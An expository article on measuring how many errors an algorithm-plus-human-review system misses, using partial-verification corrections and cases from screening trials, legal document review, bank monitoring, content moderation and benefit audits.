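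Breast screening has no safe and affordable way to verify a normal mammogram immediately, so researchers wait to see whether cancer is diagnosed later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

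The trial counted a cancer as missed if it was an interval cancer, meaning that doctors diagnosed it before the next screening round or within two years of the last scheduled screening. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. The published rates imply approximately these numbers:

| | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With AI** | 338 | 82 | 420 |
| **Without AI** | 262 | 93 | 355 |

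The two percentages are shares of the cancers found at screening or in the following interval, rather than of all the cancers present on the day of screening.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, but doctors diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. Chance may explain some of the difference. The rest would be cancers that AI-supported screening found early, while similar ones in the other group stayed hidden throughout the interval. If all 65 were of this kind, standard reading found 262 of 420 cancers, a sensitivity of 62%. Some of those hidden cancers might have turned up at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm.

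Other cancers began or became visible only after the mammogram, which makes measured sensitivity too low. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. They sorted the images into false negatives, images with minimal signs, and true negatives, in which the original readers had made no mistake.

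The cancer may still have been there, though, as a trial of MRI suggests. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, describes the trial of 1,315 women with normal mammograms but high risk scores from an AI system. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 women without an MRI scan had an interval cancer, or a tumour that was already large or had spread to the lymph nodes, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 women who had the scan. The stronger check evidently found many cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later, at least among these high-risk women.

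Both groups in the Swedish mammography trial had the same kind of follow-up, so comparing them is fairer than considering either group's sensitivity alone. But AI raised sensitivity mainly by finding about 76 more cancers at screening, not by preventing interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). An agency that counts decisions as right because nobody appealed within a year also relies on follow-up as its standard.

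### How sampling weights magnify a checker's mistakes

Even a uniform check makes mistakes, and they matter most where each checked case represents many others. Suppose the agency's second checkers are very accurate. They recognise every wrong decision and mistakenly judge only 0.5% of the correct ones to be wrong.

| Group | Expected false findings | Sampling weight | Errors wrongly added to the estimate |
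|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged and overturned** | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Flagged and upheld** | 0.7 | 5 | 4 |
| **Unflagged** | 4.7 | 20 | 95 |

The checkers found six errors among the 950 unflagged decisions, but nearly five of them are probably false. Correcting for false errors lowers the estimate of unflagged errors from 120 to about 25 and raises the capture rate from 56% to 76%. Without this correction, the agency might have spent a great deal on improving its flag to catch errors that didn't exist.

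False findings by the second checker distort the estimate more when errors are rarer. Among 950 decisions with hardly any errors, almost all the decisions a checker marks as wrong are actually correct. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of false findings grows in proportion to its size.

### Lesions in women who tested negative for HPV

In ATHENA, each woman in the random sample of those who tested negative represented about 36 women. Wrongly diagnosing one woman in that sample with a precancerous lesion would have added about 36 missed lesions to the estimate. The same mistake in a woman who had tested positive would have added about one lesion.

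Castle, Pierz and colleagues, in *A pooled analysis to compare the clinical characteristics*, give the sensitivity of ATHENA's HPV test for CIN2 or worse as 92.0% before the correction and 75.1% after it. The original paper, however, reports 92.0% as the sensitivity for CIN3 or worse. Castle and colleagues doubt that the corrected figure describes how well the test prevents cancer. To find out what the apparently missed lesions were, they pooled 19 studies with 3,396 lesions graded CIN2 or worse, 307 of them in women with a negative HPV test.

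Only 24% of the lesions in HPV-negative women were CIN3 or worse, compared with 56% in HPV-positive women. In six studies, laboratories ran a second HPV test on the same specimen. It was positive for 97% of the lesions in women whose first test was positive, but for only 36% of those in women whose first test was negative.

Castle and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent misses were real failures of the test, some came from types of HPV that rarely cause cancer, and some were harmless changes that look like precancer under the microscope. If only 36% of ATHENA's estimated misses were lesions with high-risk HPV, the test's sensitivity for those lesions would be about 89% instead of 75%.

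That calculation probably goes too far, because experts later re-examined ATHENA's tissue samples and confirmed most of the apparent misses. *Cervical Cancer Screening* (2026), a study from northern Thailand, reports that most of the lesions the HPV test had missed were still attributable to HPV after experts reviewed the slides and tested the tissue. *Surgical staging identified false HPV-negative cases in a large series* adds that none of the 305 CIN3 lesions re-examined was truly free of HPV.

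This second finding does not rule out misses by the test. The re-examination suggested several possible explanations for CIN3 in women with a negative test. One was a wrong diagnosis, which is an error in the reference standard. Another was a high-risk virus that the test had failed to detect, which is a real miss regardless of how the tissue looks on a second reading.

Castle and colleagues propose counting each lesion according to its risk of becoming cancer:

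Weighted sensitivity = Σ xᵢnᵢ among test-positive women / Σ xᵢnᵢ among all women

Here nᵢ is the number of lesions of type i and xᵢ is the weight for their cancer risk. As a rough guide, they suggest that a CIN3 lesion caused by HPV type 68 should count 0.29 times as much as one caused by type 16. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows the right weights for most other risk factors.

### Correcting for a check with known error rates

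If the agency knows how often its checkers are wrong, it can correct for their mistakes. Let p be the true share of wrong decisions in a group, h the share of wrong decisions that the checkers recognise, and e the share of correct decisions that they wrongly condemn. The share of decisions they condemn is then:

Condemned share = h × p + e × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

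p = (condemned share − e) / (h − e)

The checkers condemned 6 of the 950 unflagged decisions they reviewed, or 0.63%. With h = 100% and e = 0.5%, p is 0.13%, or 25 of the 19,000 decisions. If the checkers recognise only 80% of wrong decisions, the estimate rises to 31. The agency applies the formula to each group separately and then adds up the results.

When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on e:

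| Correct decisions wrongly condemned (e) | Estimated unflagged errors | System capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 120 | 56% |
| **0.25%** | 73 | 64% |
| **0.5%** | 25 | 76% |
| **0.6%** | 6 | 83% |
| **0.7%** | −13 | impossible |

To measure a rate of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, the agency would have to test its checkers on about 5,000 decisions already known to be correct. That is over five times the number of unflagged decisions in its sample. If the formula gives a negative result, either e is too high or the sample happened to contain few errors, and the agency can't determine which from the formula.

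Subtracting the expected false findings doesn't remove the uncertainty about how many there actually were. The standard error is still about 48 errors, as it was for the estimate of 120, but it is now almost twice the corrected estimate. The 95% interval for unflagged errors runs from zero to about 165.

The formula also assumes that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated to those of the flag and the reviewers. Kohn and colleagues think unrelated mistakes are less common in medicine than related ones, because both tests tend to miss mild or early cases. In their whooping cough example, 27 of 212 patients with a cough had the disease. A genetic test detected 10 of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%, and bacterial culture, the traditional reference standard, detected eight. The genetic test detected five of those eight, so its sensitivity measured against culture was 63%. This figure was higher because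 the patients with positive cultures were also easier for the genetic test to detect.

Second checkers may also miss the same kinds of errors as the reviewers. Suppose they recognise every error that the reviewers overturned but only half of those that the system missed. The number of missed errors would then be 320 instead of 160, and the true capture rate would be 38%. An agency that measures h on errors it already knows about won't notice this problem, since those errors are probably easier to recognise.

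Bayesian methods can handle unequal checking and imperfect checks in one model. Lu, Dendukuri and colleagues developed such a model in *A Bayesian approach to simultaneously adjusting for verification and reference standard bias* (2010). *Adjusting for differential-verification bias in diagnostic-accuracy studies* (2011) applies a related method to the elbow data. De Groot and colleagues explain that this method can estimate accuracy against each reference test as well as against the underlying disease. For an agency with only six errors, the answer would again depend largely on the priors, this time for h and e.

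### When the checker has seen the first result

A different bias arises when the index test is part of the standard for deciding who has the disease. Kohn and colleagues call it incorporation bias and explain that it raises both sensitivity and specificity. They describe a study of the blood protein troponin T as a predictor of major cardiac events. These events included heart attacks, which were defined by a raised troponin level, so the test was almost certain to predict them.

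The effect is subtler when experts decide. In a study of heart failure, two cardiologists judged each case from the patient's chart, which included the chest X-ray. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, but Kohn and colleagues think this shows only that the cardiologists gave it a lot of weight.

In oversight, the extreme version is to treat the reviewer's verdict as the truth, which makes reviewers perfect by definition. In the milder version, a second checker can see the flag or the first verdict. Suppose that seeing "upheld" or "unflagged" leads checkers to overlook half of the remaining errors. They would find seven missed errors instead of 14, and the estimated capture rate would rise from 56% to about 71%.

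The reference standard can depend partly on one of the tests even when the checkers are blinded. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish screenings. With a cut-off chosen to match the radiologists' overall sensitivity, the AI system detected 1,166 of the cancers found at screening and 126 interval cancers, while the radiologists detected 1,252 and 39. The radiologists had an advantage because their suspicions helped to decide who had further examinations. A cancer that only the AI system would have spotted was counted only if it was diagnosed within 24 months. Otherwise, the system's correct flag was counted as a false positive. An agency that tests a new flag on errors its reviewers have already confirmed will likewise favour the old flag, because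 the old flag determined which files they read.

Knowing where a decision came from can also affect a checker. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which education experts reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient. A label attributed the score to a person or to an AI system. The experts could revise the score, and the researchers measured how far the revised score was from an objective rating.

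When the original score was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label than under the human label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The researchers estimated that over half of the effect in the harsh condition came from experts attributing more ability and responsibility to the algorithm.

The experiment measured how much the experts changed a mark, not whether they recognised an error, so the 22% can't be converted directly into a capture rate. But the pattern should worry an agency that pays benefits, because if checkers defer to a program mainly when it is too harsh, a second check will undercount wrongful refusals and underpayments while counting overpayments correctly. Stratifying by the original decision would not recover the wrongful refusals that the checkers accepted.

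A biased estimate can still be informative if the direction of the bias is known. Kohn and colleagues mention a study of X-rays for detecting blocked or broken shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The surgeons who made the final diagnosis had seen the X-rays, which should have raised the measured sensitivity, but it was still inadequate. Similarly, if checkers who can see the verdicts find a low capture rate, and their only fault is a tendency to agree with those verdicts, the true rate is probably even lower.

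### Remedies and what they cost

Blinding costs the least, because stripping the earlier results from each file takes only clerical time. Some traces are hard to remove, such as a letter telling the applicant about a reversal. Hiding the fact that a program made the decision is harder, because checkers know what they have been hired to check. The agency could mix in some decisions made by staff, but it would have to pay for reading files that contribute nothing to the estimate.

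Blinded checkers can still be stricter with one group of decisions if they read it separately. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer or came from women later diagnosed with it. They detected 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% when the same images were read in ordinary screening, but specificity fell from 98% to 67%. The artificial setting may explain part of the change. Still, a checker who reads only overturned decisions, most of them wrong, will probably be quicker to judge a decision wrong than one who reads only unflagged decisions.

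Mixing the groups gives every file the same treatment, but it may make the checkers more suspicious. In the agency's mixed pile of 1,342 files, 16% of the decisions are wrong, compared with 0.6% when the unflagged ones are read alone. If the checkers do become more suspicious, they will mark more correct unflagged decisions as wrong, and each false finding counts 20 times. The agency can reduce the problem by checking a random 60 of the 240 overturned decisions instead of all of them, which lowers the share of wrong decisions in the pile to about 5.5%. The estimate of 200 overturned errors then has a standard error of about 10, which is small compared with the 49 for missed errors.

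Two checkers who work separately make fewer false findings than one. If each independently judged 0.5% of correct decisions to be wrong, both would misjudge the same correct decision only once in 40,000, though people with the same training are never that independent. The agency also needs a third person to settle disagreements, because counting only the errors that both checkers report would miss those that just one of them recognised. A second reading of every file would add 1,342 readings. If money is short, the 950 unflagged files should be reread first, because mistakes on them carry the most weight.

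*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in an earlier screening trial. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result, so the system could not influence their readings. Any image above a set risk score went to a consensus conference, which served as the adjudicator, even if neither radiologist had selected it.

Re-reading every apparent miss takes much less work, since the agency's checkers found only 14. If a senior colleague rejects five of the six unflagged errors, the estimate for that group drops from 120 to 20. But re-reading only apparent misses can't raise the estimate, so it makes the system look better than it is if checkers also overlook errors. The agency should therefore mix in some files that the first checkers passed, without telling the colleague which are which. Even if the colleague re-reads 100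 of the 944 unflagged decisions they passed and finds no errors, more than 500 overlooked errors could still remain among the 19,000.

When the groups must have different checks, de Groot and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each reference test. The agency would report one capture rate for errors visible in the file and another for errors that only a phone call would reveal. To estimate the second rate, it would also need to phone about a random sample of unflagged decisions. At an error rate near 1%, 200 such investigations would uncover about two errors, too few for a useful estimate. An agency that can't make thousands of calls can report a capture rate only for the errors that show in its files.

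## Fields that already sample what their algorithms did not flag

Lawyers, banks, online platforms and benefit agencies use software to choose which cases people review, and some also check a sample of the rest. Their methods differ mainly in whether anyone re-checks the cases that a person reviewed and dismissed. In legal document review, a check that left those cases out produced an estimate that 100% of the relevant documents had been found, when the true share was about 64%.

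### Legal document review

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that fall within the other side's requests, which are called responsive documents. A large company may have millions of emails to search, so its lawyers often use technology-assisted review. In a common version, reviewers mark each document they read as responsive or not, and the software uses their decisions to choose which unread documents to show them next. They stop when the software is finding few new responsive documents, and nobody reads the rest.

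In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of those unread documents. They multiply the share that is responsive by the total number of unread documents to estimate how many responsive documents the software missed. They then calculate recall, their name for sensitivity, by dividing the number of responsive documents found by the number found plus the estimated number missed.

This calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. A document that the software shows to a reviewer is like a flagged decision, and a responsive document that the reviewer codes as not responsive is like a wrong decision that a reviewer upholds. The elusion test never samples these miscoded documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates the effect with a hypothetical collection of five million documents.

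| Group | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read and coded responsive** | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| **Read and coded not responsive** | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| **Never read** | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last sample and gives a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000/605,000, or 37%. The software did fairly well, showing reviewers 87% of the responsive documents, but the reviewers recognised only 43% of those.

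Douglas Forrest, who wrote the article, advises plaintiffs, and plaintiffs usually want more documents from the other side. But the gap also appears in a 2024 study he cites, in which Maura Grossman and four colleagues compared the two methods on 169,000 documents from a real case. In five of their comparisons, the elusion test gave higher estimates of recall than sampling all the groups did: 94% versus 65%, 89% versus 69%, 40% versus 24%, 67% versus 42%, and 91% versus 55%.

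#### A review that seemed to find everything

The law firm Redgrave published a similar result in June 2026. According to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*, the firm's researchers had 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt reviewed in two ways: traditionally, by 24 people using learning software, and with a generative AI tool. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, his own account of the study, says the firm deliberately chose a difficult set of documents.

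The traditional team's elusion test found no responsive documents in the discard pile, which implied a recall of 100%. A legal expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing how anyone had coded them, and judged 73 to be responsive. The team had found about 47 of these, or 64%. The 95% interval is wide because the sample contained so few responsive documents, but its range of about 53% to 74% is still far below 100%. The reviewers' mistakes also affected the software, because each wrongly rejected document was used to train it as an example of a non-responsive one.

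The expert also made mistakes. When the researchers showed him the AI tool's reasoning on documents he had rejected, he changed his verdict on ten of them. If those changes were correct, the sample contained 83 responsive documents, and the traditional team had found between 57% and 69% of them, depending on how many of the ten it had caught. Cameron points out that nobody tested whether the expert would also reject documents he had accepted after reading the AI's arguments against them, and that no second expert judged whether the arguments were right or merely persuasive.

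#### What courts have ordered

A 2018 court order in a price-fixing case about chicken remains the model for a more complete check. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, set out a procedure that Grossman, the court's special master, also signed:

1. Draw 500 documents at random from those coded responsive, 500 from those that a person coded not responsive, and 2,000 from those that the software excluded from human review.
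2. Mix the 3,000 documents and remove every sign of their group and earlier coding.
3. Have a lawyer who knows the case code them all again.
4. Multiply each group's responsive share by the size of the group, and calculate recall from the three results.

This is the Begg–Greenes correction with the same three groups as in the 20,000-decision example. If the lawyers used no software, the order requires a sample of 2,500 documents from those that people rejected, so a purely human review has to pass the same test. The order treats a recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The two sides must also consider whether the missed documents are important or only repeat what is in the documents already found.

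The procedure starts only after keyword searches have narrowed the collection, so it doesn't account for responsive documents that those searches missed. In an example from ACEDS, the keywords find half of the responsive documents, and the review then finds 70% of those. The lawyers would have found only 35% of the total, but the procedure would give an estimate of 70%.

Later courts have differed on how much checking to require. In April 2025, a judge in an insulin-pricing case rejected Express Scripts' plan to base its check on an elusion sample. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that she ordered samples from the full set of documents, as in the chicken case. She did not make the company disclose which group each sampled document came from, calling that premature. Without this information, the other side could not work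 out whether the software or the reviewers had missed more.

A June 2026 ruling, by contrast, denied plaintiffs the elusion estimates they had requested. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes the lawsuit, against LinkedIn, in which an AI tool made the final decision on each document and people checked samples from each category. The tool had 204,444 documents to sort, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*. The judge refused the request because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. This puts them in a difficult position, because an elusion estimate is one of the few ways to discover such a deficiency.

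Lawyers also use the term "elusion test" for samples drawn from different sets of documents. Sidley, a law firm, describes a patent case in which the sample included both documents that matched no search term and documents that reviewers had rejected. This test covers the reviewers' misses, but a single combined figure can't show how many of the missed documents were theirs. Readers of an elusion rate therefore need to know which documents the lawyers sampled.

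### Bank transaction monitoring

Banks must report suspicious activity to the authorities. Their software raises an alert when a customer's transactions cross a threshold, such as a certain amount of cash deposited in a week. An analyst investigates the alert and either closes it or starts filing a report.

In below-the-line testing, a bank samples cases that fell just under its alert threshold, and analysts investigate them as if they were ordinary alerts. If many prove suspicious, the threshold is too high. Banks choose their own sample sizes and rarely publish the results.

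One bank's results became public through a criminal case. In 2018, the US Justice Department charged U.S. Bancorp with breaking anti-money-laundering law, partly because its bank had limited the number of alerts to what its staff could handle. The bank had tested transactions that fell below its alert thresholds, and prosecutors said that between 30% and 80% of those examined over about a year had led to a suspicious activity report. The bank responded to these results by ending the tests.

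Those percentages show that the limits were too strict, but we can't calculate a capture rate from them. Cases just under a threshold are probably suspicious more often than those far below it, and criminals whose behaviour no rule covers may never come near a threshold. The second judgement is also only an analyst's suspicion, since the bank seldom learns whether a customer was really laundering money.

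Below-the-line testing doesn't cover the alerts that analysts closed. Banks often have quality-control staff re-read some of these, but estimating everything a bank missed would require random samples of both closed alerts and activity that never raised an alert.

### Content moderation

Social media companies use software and human moderators to remove posts that break their rules, and some estimate how much violating material remains. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all content views that are of violating content, by having reviewers judge a sample of views. For the first quarter of 2025, it put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08%. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate, which was 0.16% to 0.18% in the last quarter of 2020.

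A sample of views covers both kinds of missed error, since it can include posts that the software never flagged and posts that a moderator examined and left up. The published figure combines the two, so an outsider can't tell whether the company needs better software or better moderators. The sample can't include posts that moderators wrongly removed, because people can no longer view them.

Prevalence also doesn't give the capture rate, which here is the share of views of violating posts that the system prevented. Suppose eight in 10,000 views are still of violating posts. If removals prevented another 72 such views, the system stopped 90% of them, but if removals prevented only two, it stopped 20%. To calculate the capture rate, the company would have to estimate how many views the removed posts would have received.

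When violations are rare, a precise estimate also requires a large sample. A simple random sample of 10,000 views would contain about eight violations, which gives a standard error of roughly a third of the estimate. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) simulated samples that included more of the items a classifier scored as risky. This could make the estimates much more precise, but it could also bias them when the classifier's error rates or threshold were badly matched to the true prevalence.

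Reviewers' mistakes matter even more at such low rates. If reviewers wrongly marked one acceptable view in 1,000 as a violation, they would add about ten false violations per 10,000 views, more than the eight real ones.

### Tax and benefit audits

Tax authorities choose most of the returns they audit because something about them looks wrong. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses a computer score to find these returns, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample, including returns that the score would not have selected. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to improve the score.

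Even a full audit misses some income, especially income that nobody else has reported to the IRS. The agency therefore adds an estimate of what its examiners missed, based partly on how much more some examiners find than others. Unlike most organisations described here, it tries to correct for errors in its own second check. But the correction depends on a statistical model, and comparing examiners can't reveal income that all of them would miss.

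The rules of SNAP, the US food programme in the earlier simulation of an AI review tool, require random checks. Each state regularly draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. Its quality-control reviewers re-examine each case, normally with an interview, and federal reviewers check some of those cases again. For the 2024 fiscal year, overpayments came to 9.26% of benefits and underpayments to 1.67%, giving a total error rate of 10.93%.

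The second check can go wrong when the people who run it have a reason to want a low error rate. States can face penalties for high error rates, and federal auditors reported in 2015 that some states did extra reviews of cases with errors, which reduced the number of errors those states reported. The government found data-quality problems in 42 of the 53 state agencies and published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. Extra reviews of only the cases with errors can lower the estimate but never raise it, and the same is true of re-reading only the apparent misses.

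A random sample of payments includes both cases that no algorithm flagged and flagged cases that a reviewer let stand. To calculate a capture rate from it, an agency also needs the original decision, the flag and the reviewer's verdict for each sampled case. Suppose the agency in the 20,000-decision example audits only its final payments. It would expect about 200 to be wrong, but 40 of these would be originally correct decisions that reviewers had wrongly overturned. If it counted all 200 as missed errors, it would calculate a capture rate of 50% instead of 56%.

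### An audit of AI-assigned labels

Farahat used his language model's labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay than other jobs. His estimate was about 9% using the labels alone and about 15% after correction. To find out why the two differed, he audited 650 of the 35,618 job postings. He and a second language model separately read each of the 650 without seeing its pay or its label.

The sample of 650 postings included both flagged and unflagged ones. At least 409 were unflagged. These included 73 remote jobs that the model had missed and 336 postings from the largest group, about 28,500 unflagged postings with no keyword suggesting remote work. None of the 336 was remote, so at most about 0.9% of the group, or about 250 postings, were remote.

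The missed remote jobs accounted for 91% of the bias in the pay estimate, with a 90% interval from 57% to 99%. The first 350 postings he read also gave 91%. The interval is wide because this share depends mostly on the pay of a few dozen missed jobs, but even at the lower end, misses account for more than half of the bias.

Farahat contrasts this with a study of postings in San Diego by Battaglia and colleagues, who also used a classifier to label remote jobs. They drew 1,000 postings at random but read only the 26 that the classifier had flagged, nine of which were not remote. Because they did not read the other 974, they could not measure how many remote jobs the classifier had missed. Farahat describes a later analysis of the same data that assumed misses were as common as false alarms, or twice as common. His own data had about 21 misses for every false alarm.

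### Who re-checks the reviewers?

The practices differ in which of the two groups of negative cases they sample.

| Practice | Samples unflagged cases? | Samples cases that reviewers let stand? |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual elusion test** | Yes | No |
| **Three-group test from the chicken case** | Yes, apart from documents that keywords removed | Yes, as a separate group |
| **Below-the-line testing** | Only those just under the threshold | No |
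| **Prevalence sampling** | Yes | Yes, but mixed with the unflagged cases |
| **Random tax and benefit audits** | Yes | Yes, but usually mixed with the unflagged cases |
| **Farahat's label audit** | Yes | No reviewers took part |

Only the three-group test measures reviewers' misses separately. The usual elusion test and below-the-line testing omit reviewers' misses, although people make the final decision in both fields. Prevalence sampling and random audits include them in the total, and an organisation could separate them by recording what happened to each sampled case before the second check.

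The omission can make a change look like an improvement when it isn't one. Suppose a bank lowers its threshold and sends its analysts twice as many alerts. Below-the-line testing will find fewer suspicious cases below the new threshold. But if the analysts respond by closing alerts after a quick look, the bank may miss more suspicious cases than before, and the test will not detect the increase.

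The reasoning behind the proof by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also applies to reviewers. A sample of unread documents, however large, gives no upper bound on how many responsive documents a reviewer wrongly rejected.

### What an oversight audit should disclose

*STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains a 30-item checklist for medical researchers, and several of the items apply directly to partial verification. Researchers should draw a flow diagram showing how many people received each test, how many did not, and why. They should also say how they handled missing and unclear results, and whether the people who applied the reference standard knew the index test result. They should publish counts, not just percentages, and give an interval for each estimate.

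The flow diagram matters because incomplete verification is common. Cohen and colleagues cite a finding that it occurs in up to 26% of diagnostic studies. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for AI, has 40 items and calls for more detail on the data, the AI system and possible bias against particular groups.

QUADAS-2 is a tool for judging other people's studies. Its questions include whether every patient received the reference standard, whether they all received the same one, and whether the analysis included everyone. In the 20,000-decision example, the answer to the first question is no. To decide whether that gap matters, a reader needs to know how the agency chose which cases to check.

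The agency's flow chart would look like this:

```
20,000 automated decisions
|
+-- 1,000 flagged and reviewed
|   |
|   +-- 240 overturned
|   |      240 checked: 200 wrong, 40 right
|   |        0 not checked
|   |
|   +-- 760 upheld
|          152 checked: 8 wrong, 144 right
|          608 not checked
|
+-- 19,000 unflagged
           950 checked: 6 wrong, 944 right
        18,050 not checked
```

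"Wrong" and "right" refer to the original automated decision. The agency should then explain how it carried out the audit. The entries below assume that it followed the advice on sampling and blinding.

| Item | The agency's entry |
|---|---|
| **How it chose cases** | All overturned decisions, and random samples of one in five upheld decisions and one in twenty unflagged ones. A computer drew the list before anyone opened a file, and checkers could not replace a file. |
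| **Sampling weights** | 1 for overturned, 5 for upheld and 20 for unflagged decisions |
| **Second check** | Checkers applied one written standard to the original evidence. They read the groups in mixed order and could not see the flag or the verdict. |
| **Missing or unclear results** | None |
| **Method of correction** | Begg–Greenes, with the three groups kept separate |

The results should include the uncorrected figures, so that readers can see how much difference the correction makes.

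| Measure | Checked cases pooled | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed errors** | 14 | 160 | about 90 to 290 |
| **Sensitivity of the flag** | 97% | 67% | 48% to 81% |
| **Sensitivity of the reviewers** | 96% | 83% | 73% to 90% |
| **System capture rate** | 93% | 56% | 41% to 70% |

Cohen and colleagues also recommend discussing the likely direction and size of any remaining bias. The agency's intervals account only for sampling error. If its checkers wrongly marked 0.5% of correct decisions as errors, the capture rate would be about 76%, which is outside the interval in the table. The agency should therefore report how often its checkers disagree and what the capture rate would be under several plausible checker error rates.

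Reports should show how much unclear results could change an estimate. Farahat's two readers agreed on only 67% to 73% of postings before they settled their differences, and some postings didn't say where the employee would work. He therefore reported the pay difference under two assumptions about those postings. Suppose the agency's checkers were unsure about three of the 944 unflagged decisions they counted as right. If all three were wrong, the estimate of missed errors would rise by 60 and the capture rate would fall to 48%.

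To follow STARD-AI, the agency would also name the algorithm's version and report results by applicant group. Its sample turned up only six unflagged errors, too few to estimate capture rates reliably for each group. It should still publish the counts so that others can combine them with later audits.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, to monitor how the systems work, and to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Those logs could supply some of the counts for the flow chart. But the Act does not explicitly require organisations to re-check a random sample of unflagged or upheld decisions, or to estimate how many errors their overseers miss.

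The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of the automated tools they use to moderate content. It does not require them to base these figures on a random sample of the posts they left up, or to give a separate error rate for human moderators.

The strictest requirements come from outside AI law. SNAP's rules require states to re-examine random cases whether or not they use an algorithm. The order in the chicken case required a blind check of both the software's and the reviewers' rejections, but it bound only the parties.
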